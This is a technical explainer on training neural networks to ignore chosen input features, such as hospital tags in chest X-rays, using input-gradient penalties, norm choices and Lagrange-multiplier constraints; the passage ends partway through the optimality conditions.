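# Limiting a neural network's sensitivity to chosen inputs: constrained training and input-gradient penalties

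## What does it mean for a network not to depend on an input?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's outputs match known answers, called labels, on a set of examples. The loss measures how badly they match. This procedure doesn't specify which parts of the input the network should use. If a stamp in the corner of an X-ray predicts the diagnosis as well as the lungs do, a network that relies on the stamp reaches the same low loss as one that relies on the lungs. Constrained training and input-gradient penalties let the developer mark parts of the input and train the network so that its output hardly changes when those parts change.

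Developers usually want a network not to depend on an input because the input is a shortcut feature, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images where every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network learned position instead of shape. It did well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved. An ordinary test set cannot expose this problem because it comes from the same source as the training data, so position predicts the label there too. The training data fit both rules, so the network cannot infer from them which one its developer intended.

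### The hospital tag

The best-known real case is a pneumonia detector described in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images counted as pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and in Indiana. The network was trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together and scored by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random pneumonia image above a random image without pneumonia (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the Mount Sinai and NIH test.

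A second experiment, using training sets that differed only in each hospital's pneumonia rate, makes the cause fairly clear. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its numbers are rough, but the gap with unbalanced rates is far too large to be noise.

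The tag is a metal token that radiology technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, and the tokens differ between hospitals. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to name the hospital and showed that it responded strongly to the token. This is a little weaker than the version Geirhos and colleagues retell, in which the pneumonia model itself had learned to detect the token. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) give more direct evidence in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They swapped the left/right markers between COVID-positive and COVID-negative X-rays. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, a marker typical of the negative ones lowered them, and both effects were larger than those of swapping random patches of the same size.

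### Masks, input gradients and norms

The input is $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, for example the brightness of each pixel, and the output is $f(x)$, for example the predicted probability of pneumonia. A mask $m$ is a list of zeros and ones of the same length as $x$. Entries with $m_i = 1$ mark the chosen coordinates, on which the output should not depend; all others are relevant coordinates. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) attaches a separate mask to each training example. Heo, Piratla and colleagues concede there that drawing masks by hand can be impractical, though software can often produce them when the nuisance feature recurs systematically.

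The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs, with the weights held fixed:

$$\nabla_x f = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\right).$$

Each entry of the input gradient $\nabla_x f$ is the rate at which the output changes as one input entry changes. (Ordinary training uses a different gradient, that of the loss with respect to the weights.) Multiplying the input gradient entry by entry with the mask, $m \odot \nabla_x f$, keeps the derivatives for the chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero. A norm measures the size of the resulting vector. This is usually the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squares, so the vector (3, 4) has norm 5. A gradient penalty is a term in the training loss that grows with this size, and a sensitivity budget, ε, is the largest size a constraint allows.

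Smoothing is less selective because it makes the output vary more slowly with all inputs. The most common form is weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Smoothing reduces the network's response to the lungs as well as to the tag.

### Small derivative, small change, no information

"The output does not depend on the tag" can mean three different things, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for another.

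It can mean that the output's derivative with respect to that input is small at a particular point. The derivative describes only the effect of very small changes. Let $x_2$ be 0 when the tag is absent and 1 when it is present, and suppose the output is $1/(1+e^{-20(x_2-0.5)})$, a steep S-shaped curve. The derivative is below 0.001 at both $x_2 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, so measuring it on real images, where $x_2$ is always 0 or 1, would show almost no sensitivity. Yet adding the tag changes the output from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

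It can also mean that the output changes little over a finite range, such as when one hospital's tag is replaced with another's. DeGrave and colleagues tested this by swapping markers. The output can change little even where the derivative is large. For example, the function $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x)$ has slope 10 at zero but always stays within 0.001 of zero. If the derivative stays small along the whole path between two inputs, it limits the change in output, which is at most the derivative's largest magnitude on the path times the path's length. Anyone moving a model to a new hospital cares about the finite change, for which the derivative at the training points is an easily computed proxy.

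Finally, it can mean that the output carries no information about the feature, so that nobody could use it to guess the hospital better than chance. This requirement is much stronger and often mistaken. A perfect pneumonia detector would give higher scores at Mount Sinai on average, because more patients there have pneumonia. Its scores would reveal something about the hospital without responding to the tag. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) formally treats the relation between invariance and information. If a prediction would have stayed the same had a feature been different, certain conditional independences follow, meaning that the prediction adds no information about the feature once suitable other variables are known. Whether such independences are evidence of invariance is a separate question.

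A network's output can depend on the hospital even if it has no sensitivity to the token's pixels, because the rest of the image can also reveal the hospital. In a sample of NIH images, Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

Similarly, a component inside a network can carry information that the output doesn't use. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. The network cuts an image into patches and uses components called attention heads to weight them. One head concentrated on the annotated corner in 123 of 200 chest X-rays, and still did so in 121 of those after the researchers retrained the whole network on X-rays. But when they disabled that head in a diagnostic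 classifier, predictions changed no more often on the affected images (4.9%) than on the others (5.2%). They conclude that other components also carry the same signal. That may be right, but a classifier that didn't use the annotation would give the same result, and when they edited the images, they measured the effect on the head's attention, not on the diagnosis.

### Why not delete the input?

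Covering the tag with a black rectangle is simpler than any penalty if the tag always sits in the same place and the rectangle hides nothing else of value. It also makes both the derivative and the finite change exactly zero.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, argue against deleting inputs as a general policy. Masks may be imprecise even when a person draws them, and deletion removes any useful information they cover by mistake. A penalty only discourages the network from using the masked pixels, so a strong enough signal in them can still affect the output. Deleting the same inputs from every example also treats each feature as important either everywhere or nowhere, whereas in a nonlinear model many features matter only in the context of particular examples. The position of the misleading input may also vary. In one of their datasets, a misleading grey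 patch appears in a randomly chosen corner of each image, so deletion would require a mask for every new image after deployment. The penalty needs masks only during training, and not for every training example.

*MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (Miao, Rehman and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that deleting part of the input hurts performance. They blacked out everything but the lungs and trained networks to detect five abnormalities. A tight mask consistently lowered detection, while a looser one that left the area around the lungs visible recovered part of the loss. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the test images came from the same NIH collection as the training images and the split was by image, not by patient. Part of what the tight mask removed may therefore have been shortcuts that helped on that test.

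There are also inputs that should not be deleted. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) describes a model from Caruana and colleagues that learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked, but it was dangerous as a guide to who needs care. Deleting asthma from the record would remove the bad rule along with a genuine risk factor. A gradient penalty on asthma does not solve this either, since it weakens the model's dependence on asthma, while the correct model needs a dependence of the opposite sign.

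Deletion and penalties also leave in place any shortcut outside the mask, and a rectangular mask in a corner of the image would cover none of the following examples. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that networks still learned to exploit differences between data sources after the researchers had cropped the images to the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues found that their models relied on how the patient was positioned, and that networks can readily detect the patient's sex, which might also serve as a shortcut. *RoentMod* (2025) proposes that a model may also use signs of one disease as a surrogate for another.

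### Where the penalty comes from

Input-gradient penalties were first used to help networks do better on new data, not to prevent shortcuts. In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, Drucker and Le Cun (1992) reasoned that small changes in an input should not change the output, so they added a term to the loss that grows with the derivatives over all inputs. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, write the modern version as $H + \lambda \lVert \nabla_x H \rVert^2$, where $H$ is the ordinary loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method is called double backpropagation because one backward pass through the network gives the input gradient and a second differentiates the gradient's size with respect to the weights.

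At about the same time, in *Tangent Prop*, Simard, Victorri and colleagues penalised the output's sensitivity only along selected directions. For example, a handwritten 3 remains a 3 after a slight rotation, so the output should not change. To find the direction in pixel space along which rotation moves the image, they rotated the image by a tiny angle, subtracted the original and divided by the angle. The penalty pushes the output's derivative along that direction towards zero, but the network can still respond to other changes.

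A mask is a special case of this, in which the selected directions are the axes of individual inputs. Ross and colleagues introduced human annotations. For each example, a person marks the inputs that should not matter, and the loss penalizes the gradient with respect to those inputs. They also considered forcing gradients to be large on the relevant inputs, but rejected this because gradients should be small for examples that the model classifies with confidence, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be for other examples.

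### Lagrange multipliers

A penalty and a hard limit are closely related, and the link between them is the Lagrange multiplier. Suppose the task is to minimise $(w-3)^2$ subject to $w \le 1$. Without the limit the answer would be $w = 3$; with it, the best available value is $w = 1$, at a loss of 4. The Lagrangian folds the limit into the objective with a non-negative weight $\lambda$:

$$L(w, \lambda) = (w-3)^2 + \lambda (w - 1).$$

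Setting the derivative in $w$ to zero gives $2(w-3) + \lambda = 0$, so $\lambda = 4$ at $w = 1$. Minimising $(w-3)^2 + 4w$ without the limit also gives $w = 1$, so a penalty with the right weight gives the same solution as the constraint. The multiplier is also approximately the rate at which the loss falls as the limit is loosened. Raising the limit from 1 to 1.1 lowers the loss from 4 to 3.61, a fall of 0.39, or roughly 4 times 0.1. If the limit were $w \le 5$, the solution would be the same as with no limit, and $\lambda$ would be zero.

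### A running example

A problem with two inputs is enough to show most of what a limit on sensitivity does. The quantity to predict, $y$, has mean 0 and variance 1. The relevant coordinate is a noisy measurement, $x_1 = y + n$, where the noise $n$ is independent of $y$ and also has mean 0 and variance 1. The chosen coordinate is a shortcut that happens to be perfect in the training data, $x_2 = y$. The model is linear, $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and its mean squared error in training is

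$$(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + w_1^2.$$

Ordinary training reduces this error to zero by setting $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$, so the model's output is just the shortcut and doesn't depend on the real measurement. Suppose that when the model is used, $x_2$ is independent of $y$ but still has mean 0 and variance 1. The error is then the variance of $y - x_2$, which is 2. This is worse than always guessing zero, which would give an error of 1.

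The input gradient here is $(w_1, w_2)$ at every point. Changing $x_2$ by $\delta$ changes the output by exactly $w_2\delta$, so in a linear model a small derivative guarantees a small finite change. Deleting $x_2$ means setting $w_2 = 0$. The best $w_1$ is then $1/2$, which gives an error of 1/2 both in training and in use. The output still carries information about the shortcut $x_2$, because both are correlated with $y$. In the training data, the correlation between the output and $x_2$ is about 0.71.

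## How is a limit on sensitivity written as a constraint?

In the two-input example, a sensitivity budget relaxes the requirement $w_2 = 0$ to $|w_2| \le \varepsilon$, and training looks for the lowest error among the models that stay within the budget. For a network $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, the general problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(f_\theta) \le \varepsilon.$$

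Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data, and $S$ measures how strongly the output responds to the chosen coordinates. Usually $S$ is a measure of the size of the masked input gradient, $g(x) = m \odot \nabla_x f_\theta(x)$.

In the linear example, for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, the best model under the constraint reaches the limit, so $w_2 = \varepsilon$ and $w_1 = (1-\varepsilon)/2$. Its training error is $(1-\varepsilon)^2/2$, and its error once the shortcut stops predicting anything is $1/2 + 3\varepsilon^2/2$. A limit of 0.2 therefore raises the training error from 0 to 0.32 and lowers the error without a working shortcut from 2 to 0.56.

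A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, and this one has only one chosen coordinate, so $|w_2|$ was the obvious choice for $S$. For a real network, the developer has to decide where the limit applies, which norm to use, which output to differentiate, and whether to use a derivative at all.

### On average, at each example, or throughout a region

The loosest version is a single constraint on an average over the data, such as $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)\rVert^2 \le \varepsilon^2$. *Learning Globally Smooth Functions on Manifolds* (Cerviño, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) points out that small gradients on most inputs can then offset large ones on others. Suppose the gradient has size 1 on 1% of the X-rays and 0 on the rest. The mean square is 0.01, which satisfies the constraint with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, even though the 1% could be every image from one small hospital.

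A stricter version sets a separate limit at every training example, $\lVert g(x_i)\rVert \le \varepsilon$ for all $i$. In *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) formulate a general problem that allows both average and pointwise requirements.

Neither version limits what happens when one hospital's token replaces another's. To see what would, take a change $\delta$ that alters only the chosen coordinates, and follow the output along the straight path from $x$ to $x + \delta$. Let $h(t) = f(x + t\delta)$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. By the chain rule $h'(t) = g(x + t\delta)\cdot\delta$, because $\delta$ is zero outside the mask. If $f$ is differentiable along the path, the mean value theorem guarantees some $t^*$ between 0 and 1 at which $h'(t^*)$ equals the total change $h(1) - h(0)$, so

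$$|f(x+\delta) - f(x)| = |g(x + t^*\delta)\cdot\delta| \le \lVert g(x + t^*\delta)\rVert_2\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2.$$

Because the theorem doesn't give the value of $t^*$, using the inequality requires a limit on the gradient at every point of the path, not just at $x$. For example, the steep S-shaped curve described earlier is nearly flat at both ends but has a slope of 5 in the middle.

The strictest version requires $\lVert g(x)\rVert \le \varepsilon$ throughout a region. *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing* (Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti, 2020) starts from a limit on how much the output may differ between any two inputs, relative to their distance, and rewrites it as a limit on the gradient over the whole domain. The paper assumes that the domain is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two inputs in the domain stays inside it.

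*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) limits the gradient only within a ball around each input. It argues that a good classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them, so these transitions would dominate any global limit. In the paper's experiments, the local limits were up to 8 times smaller than the global ones. This is a good argument against a global limit when the gradient covers all input coordinates, but a much weaker one when it covers only the chosen coordinates. A network that ignores the tag has a masked gradient of zero everywhere, including at the boundary between sick and healthy lungs, so a global limit on $g$ does not rule out the intended solution.

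One drawback is that the network also has to be flat on the blends of two tokens that lie along the path between them, even though no hospital produces such blends. Cerviño and colleagues object to limits that cover the whole input space for the same reason, and restrict theirs to the surface where they assume real data lies.

A developer can check only finitely many points, and the network may violate the limit between them. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, trained a small network to be an increasing function of one input. They enforced a non-negative slope at 200 grid points and then checked the slope at 10,000. With an ordinary penalty on negative slopes, only 2 of 100 runs passed the finer check. The violations were tiny, and the researchers attribute them largely to drift during training. But with a more flexible network built from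 sine functions, the penalty reached zero on the grid while the slope remained negative between grid points. These networks had only one input, and a grid covering the possible combinations of pixel values in an image would be far too large to check.

Random samples do give some assurance about new inputs. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, consider a model that satisfies its constraint at $k$ random inputs, and score violations from 0 to 1. With 95% confidence, the expected violation on a new input is at most

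$$2R_k + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 80}{2k}},$$

where $R_k$ measures how flexible the class of models is. The square root is about 0.05 for 1,000 inputs. For a large network $R_k$ may be so big that the bound is worthless, and there is some evidence that the problem is real. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, found a striking gap between the sizes of input gradients on training images and on test images. They measured gradients of the loss over all pixels, without a mask, but a developer who enforces a limit only at the training points should expect something similar. It is worth measuring $g$ on images that the training never used.

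### Which norm: the dual-norm rule

The right norm for the gradient depends on the changes that the developer wants to guard against. For a small change $\delta$, the change in output is approximately $g \cdot \delta = \sum_i g_i\delta_i$. Write $\lVert v\rVert_p = (\sum_i |v_i|^p)^{1/p}$ for the $p$-norm, with $\lVert v\rVert_\infty$ the largest absolute entry. Hölder's inequality gives

$$|g\cdot\delta| \le \lVert g\rVert_q\,\lVert\delta\rVert_p, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1,$$

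and for every $g$ some $\delta$ makes the two sides equal. The largest first-order change over all perturbations with $p$-norm at most $\kappa$ is therefore

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \kappa} g\cdot\delta = \kappa\,\lVert g\rVert_q.$$

The $q$-norm is called the dual of the $p$-norm. Three cases cover most uses:

- If every chosen coordinate may move by up to $\kappa$ ($p = \infty$), the worst change moves each one by $\kappa$ in the direction of its derivative's sign. The output changes by $\kappa\sum_i|g_i|$, which is $\kappa$ times the 1-norm.
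- If the Euclidean length of the change is at most $\kappa$ ($p = 2$), the worst change points along $g$, and the 2-norm is its own dual.
- If the absolute changes may add up to at most $\kappa$ ($p = 1$), the worst change spends everything on the coordinate with the largest derivative, and the relevant norm is $\max_i|g_i|$.

For $g = (3, 4)$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, the worst first-order changes are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the rule for the gradient of the loss. They note that higher-order terms may outweigh the first-order term for changes of finite size, though the first-order term dominated in their experiments. If the limit $\lVert g\rVert_q \le \varepsilon$ holds along the whole path from the original input to the changed one, the output changes by at most $\varepsilon\lVert\delta\rVert_p$, with no approximation.

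The wrong norm can make a budget much looser than intended. Suppose the mask covers $D$ coordinates and $\lVert g\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon$. If every chosen coordinate moves by 1, then $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{D}$, and the output can change by as much as $\varepsilon\sqrt{D}$. This happens when each derivative equals $\varepsilon/\sqrt{D}$ in absolute value and each coordinate moves in the direction of its derivative's sign. A token of 30 by 30 pixels has $D = 900$, so a 2-norm budget of 0.01 allows a change of 0.3, while a 1-norm budget of 0.01 allows a change of only 0.01. If the output is a probability, a change of 0.3 could turn a 40% risk into a 70% risk. The choice of norm matters most when many pixels carry the same shortcut, because splitting the network's dependence equally over a hundred copies cuts the 2-norm tenfold and leaves the 1-norm unchanged.

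Limiting the 1-norm guards against the worst pattern of changes, but that does not always make it the better choice. If each pixel moved up or down by 1 at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the output would typically change by about $\lVert g\rVert_2$. Replacing one token with another is neither random nor the worst case. If the developer knows the exact difference $v$ between the two tokens, the directional derivative $g \cdot v$ is more relevant than any norm, and limiting it amounts to applying Tangent Prop to the token.

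*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) calls the max-norm penalty unappealing because it acts on the gradient in only one direction. A hard limit of $\varepsilon$ on the max-norm keeps every derivative within $\varepsilon$, but it still lets the output change by as much as $D\varepsilon$ when all $D$ coordinates move by 1.

Many implementations square the norm. This doesn't change the constraint at a single input, because $\lVert g\rVert \le \varepsilon$ and $\lVert g\rVert^2 \le \varepsilon^2$ are the same condition. In an average over inputs, however, squaring gives more weight to the few images with large gradients. In the earlier case with a gradient of 1 on 1% of the images, the average norm is 0.01, while the square root of the average square is 0.1. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) traces the two forms to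 different assumptions about the perturbation. A hard cap on its size leads to the plain norm, and a penalty that grows with the square of its size leads to the squared norm.

### Which output to differentiate

A classifier offers several outputs to differentiate, and the choice can matter more than the norm. With two classes, the network computes two raw scores called logits, $z_1$ and $z_2$. Their difference $d = z_1 - z_2$ is the margin, and the probability of the first class is $p = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. Since $dp/dd = p(1-p)$, the chain rule gives

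$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla d, \qquad \nabla \log p = (1-p)\,\nabla d, \qquad \nabla\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big] = (1-2p)\,\nabla d.$$

All of these are multiples of the margin's gradient, but the multiplier depends on the network's confidence. In the table, the first class is the favoured one.

| Output differentiated | Factor on $\nabla d$ | $d = 0$ | $d = 2$ | $d = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
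| Probability | $p(1-p)$ | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| Log-probability of the favoured class | $1-p$ | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Sum of log-probabilities | $1-2p$ | 0 | −0.76 | −0.99 |

A budget $\varepsilon$ on any of these outputs lets the margin's gradient grow to $\varepsilon$ divided by the absolute value of the factor. With a budget of 0.01 on the probability, the margin's gradient can be at most 0.04 for a patient with a predicted probability of 0.5, but about 1.5 for a patient with $d = 5$. A limit on the probability or log-probability therefore has almost no effect on examples that the network classifies confidently.

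Training can also shrink the probability's gradient without making the network depend less on the tag. For an example with $d = 5$ and a margin gradient of size 1, the probability's gradient is about 0.0067. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles both the margin and its gradient. The network then depends on the tag twice as strongly, but the probability's gradient falls to about 0.0001.

The sum of log-probabilities has the opposite weakness. It constrains confident examples almost fully but has no effect at $d = 0$, where the smallest change to the input changes the decision. Ross and colleagues used this version because they found that penalising log-probabilities worked best. Summing over the classes gave slightly more stable results than using the predicted class alone, though they report that the two were comparable. The same problem remains with more classes. For $K$ classes, the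 gradient of the sum is $\sum_j (1 - Kp_j)\nabla z_j$. When two classes tie, their logits get equal coefficients, so the difference between them, which decides the prediction, cancels out.

Many penalties differentiate the loss instead. For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the size of the factor is $1-p$, where $p$ is now the probability of the correct label. Such a penalty has little effect on confident correct answers and nearly full effect on confident wrong ones. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the same factor in gradients with respect to a language model's weights, which can help trace a prediction back to training documents. The cross-entropy gradient vanishes there too as the model becomes confident. The paper compares it with the gradient of the log-odds, which equal the margin when there are two classes. The gradient of the log-odds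 with respect to the logits does not vanish.

Constraining the gradient of a single logit is a mistake, because the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, depends only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logit gradients arbitrarily while leaving the probabilities, the loss and the loss gradients unchanged. For example, subtracting $z_1(x)$ from both logits in a two-class network makes the first logit and its gradient zero for every input. That gradient then satisfies any budget, although the network's predictions are exactly the same as before. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) applies the idea to heat maps that are supposed to show which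 part of an image a classifier relied on. Altering a network in this way radically changed the heat maps computed from logits but left those computed from probabilities unchanged.

Differences between logits, which Hein and Andriushchenko use, avoid the problem. Their theorem carries over directly to the chosen coordinates. If the $q$-norm of the margin's masked gradient stays below $\varepsilon$ throughout the region, a change of $p$-norm $\kappa$ in those coordinates moves the margin by at most $\kappa\varepsilon$, so it cannot reverse a decision whose margin is larger than $\kappa\varepsilon$. The same limit keeps the probability's gradient below $\varepsilon/4$. The margin is therefore the safest default for a classifier, though limiting it may be stricter than necessary on confident examples, where even a fairly large shift in the margin barely changes the probability.

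### Swapped inputs and signs

A developer who can produce the altered inputs may not need a derivative. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, group together the versions of an image that should get the same answer, such as small rotations and shifts. They first require the output to be constant within each group. Since it is generally impossible to impose this exactly on a neural network, they relax it to

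$$\sup_{x' \in G(x)} h\big(f(x), f(x')\big) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $G(x)$ is the group that contains $x$, the supremum picks out its worst member, and $h$ measures how far apart two outputs are. One choice of $h$ is the squared difference. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

For the hospital tag, $G(x)$ would contain the same X-ray with each hospital's token pasted in. The constraint then directly limits the effect of swapping tokens, without assuming anything about the path between them. It also suits yes-or-no inputs such as asthma, for which a derivative describes a change that cannot occur. But the developer has to list the replacements, and the limit covers only those on the list. A gradient limit needs only the mask, and Ross and colleagues preferred gradients partly because they don't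 require rules for generating altered inputs in each new domain.

For small changes and two classes, the KL divergence is roughly $\tfrac12 p(1-p)(\Delta d)^2$, where $\Delta d$ is the change in the margin $d$. A KL limit is therefore also looser for confident predictions, though less so than a limit on the probability, because the factor on $\Delta d$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ rather than $p(1-p)$ itself. This square root falls from 0.5 at $d = 0$ to about 0.08 at $d = 5$.

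Chamon and Ribeiro also limit the KL divergence between a model's predictions on an input and on an altered copy. In their fairness application, the copy might differ in a person's recorded gender. Individual predictions may still change a great deal if the limit holds only on average. A limit that holds for almost every person is related to counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction would have been the same with a different value of the protected attribute.

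Yang and colleagues also prove that invariance does not reduce accuracy on unaltered images if, once we know which group an image belongs to, the particular version carries no further information about the label. This condition is reasonable for rotations, since a slightly rotated cat is still a cat. The hospital tag violates it in the training data, because two X-rays that differ only in their tags have different chances of pneumonia. We should therefore expect training accuracy to drop when the constraint works, as in the linear example.

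Shape constraints limit the sign of a derivative instead of its size. In *PenDer*, Gupta, Marla and colleagues (2021) require that an applicant's predicted chance of admission to law school never fall as their test score rises, all else equal. They impose $\partial f/\partial x_k \ge 0$ at every training point for each feature $k$ that should have this property. Limiting the size of one derivative to $\varepsilon$ takes two constraints of this kind, $\varepsilon - \partial f/\partial x_k \ge 0$ and $\varepsilon + \partial f/\partial x_k \ge 0$, so methods for one type of limit mostly work for the other.

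A sign constraint suits the asthma example better than a budget. The constraint $f(\text{asthma}) - f(\text{no asthma}) \ge 0$ rules out the dangerous rule without forcing the dependence to zero. It also permits a model that ignores asthma. Gupta and colleagues found nearly this result with a competing method, which produced a curve that never fell as the test score rose but was almost flat.

### What ε means and how to set it

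For a gradient limit, $\varepsilon$ has units of output per unit of input. If the output is a probability, a limit of 0.01 for pixels that run from 0 to 1 becomes about 0.00004 when they run from 0 to 255. If the chosen coordinates have different units, such as years and milligrams, a norm that combines their partial derivatives is meaningless until the inputs are rescaled. For a limit on the difference between two outputs, $\varepsilon$ is in units of the output, which makes it easier to discuss with a doctor.

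The effect of a sensitivity limit also depends on the number of input coordinates, $D$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that if each pixel may change by a fixed amount, the $p$-norm of the whole change grows like $D^{1/p}$. Doubling an image's resolution in both directions quadruples the number of pixels under the token, so the same 2-norm limit on sensitivity allows twice as large a change in output.

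A sensible way to set $\varepsilon$ is to start from the largest acceptable change in the output. Suppose a hospital accepts that the tag may move the predicted probability by at most 0.05, and each of the 900 pixels can move by up to 1. By the dual-norm rule, the 1-norm of the masked gradient must stay below 0.05 along the path. If the constraint uses the 2-norm instead, the limit is $0.05/30$, or about 0.0017. If the tokens in use never differ by more than 10 in Euclidean length, a 2-norm limit of 0.005 is enough.

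Ordinary validation data can't be used to choose $\varepsilon$. In the linear example, as $\varepsilon$ increases, the error on data from the training source keeps falling until $\varepsilon$ reaches 1, while the error in use keeps rising. Tuning requires either data from a source where the shortcut fails or a requirement fixed in advance. Gupta and colleagues avoid fixing minimum sensitivities in advance because the right value may differ between examples. An upper limit on sensitivity to a nuisance input is easier to justify because the ideal sensitivity is zero for every example.

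If the tolerance is too small, the constraint may rule out every good classifier. Pukdee and colleagues allow that even the best available classifier may violate the constraint, for instance because someone drew the mask badly.

One can also fix an acceptable loss and minimise the sensitivity, as Cerviño and colleagues do. Krishnan and colleagues study both versions of the problem and show that the loss function and the data determine the minimum sensitivity any model can have at a given loss. Fixing the loss suits engineers who know how much error they can accept, but it is risky when the loss comes from data that contain the shortcut. In the linear example, the least sensitive model that meets a target training error of 0.08 has $w_2 = 0.6$. Despite its low training error, its error in use is 1.04, slightly worse than always guessing zero.

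## How do Lagrange multipliers turn the constraint into a gradient penalty?

The derivation is shortest for a single constraint on the average squared size of the masked gradient, $g_\theta(x) = m \odot \nabla_x f_\theta(x)$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_\theta(x)\rVert^2 \le \varepsilon^2.$$

As in the one-variable example, the Lagrangian adds the excess over the budget to the loss, with weight $\lambda \ge 0$:

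$$L(\theta, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big] + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_\theta(x)\rVert^2 - \varepsilon^2\big).$$

Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Duality*, define it in this way for any constrained problem, convex or not.

Now hold $\lambda$ fixed. The term $-\lambda\varepsilon^2$ doesn't contain $\theta$, so it shifts $L$ by the same amount for every network and has no effect on which network has the lowest value. Dropping it leaves

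$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda\,\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f_\theta(x)\rVert^2\Big],$$

which is the ordinary loss plus a gradient penalty on the chosen coordinates. (Similar penalties also follow from assumptions about noisy or worst-case inputs.)

This expression no longer contains the budget $\varepsilon$. A developer who fixes $\lambda$ chooses how heavily training penalises sensitivity, but finds out only afterwards how much sensitivity remains. To recover the original constraint, $\lambda$ has to depend on the network. If a network exceeds the budget, the bracket in $L$ is positive, and $L$ grows without limit as $\lambda$ increases. If the network is within budget, the bracket is zero or negative, and the largest value of $L$ is the loss itself, at $\lambda = 0$. The constrained problem is therefore the same as minimising over $\theta$ the maximum of $L$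 over $\lambda$.

The dual problem reverses the order, minimising over networks first and then maximising over $\lambda$. For any fixed penalty weight $\lambda \ge 0$, a network within budget has a value of $L$ no higher than its loss, so the minimum of $L$ is a lower bound on the best loss achievable within the budget. Maximising over $\lambda$ then gives the highest such bound, which for convex problems normally equals the constrained optimum. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that if the loss and the constraint are convex and a multiplier exists, the constrained minimiser also minimises the loss plus the penalty, with that multiplier as the penalty weight.

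### The optimality conditions

Let $S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_\theta(x)\rVert^2$. The four Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions link a solution to its multiplier.

- Stationarity: $\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \lambda\,\nabla_\theta S = 0$. To first order, any change in the weights that lowers the loss raises the penalty by the same amount.
- Primal feasibility: $S(\theta) \le \varepsilon^2$. The network is within budget.
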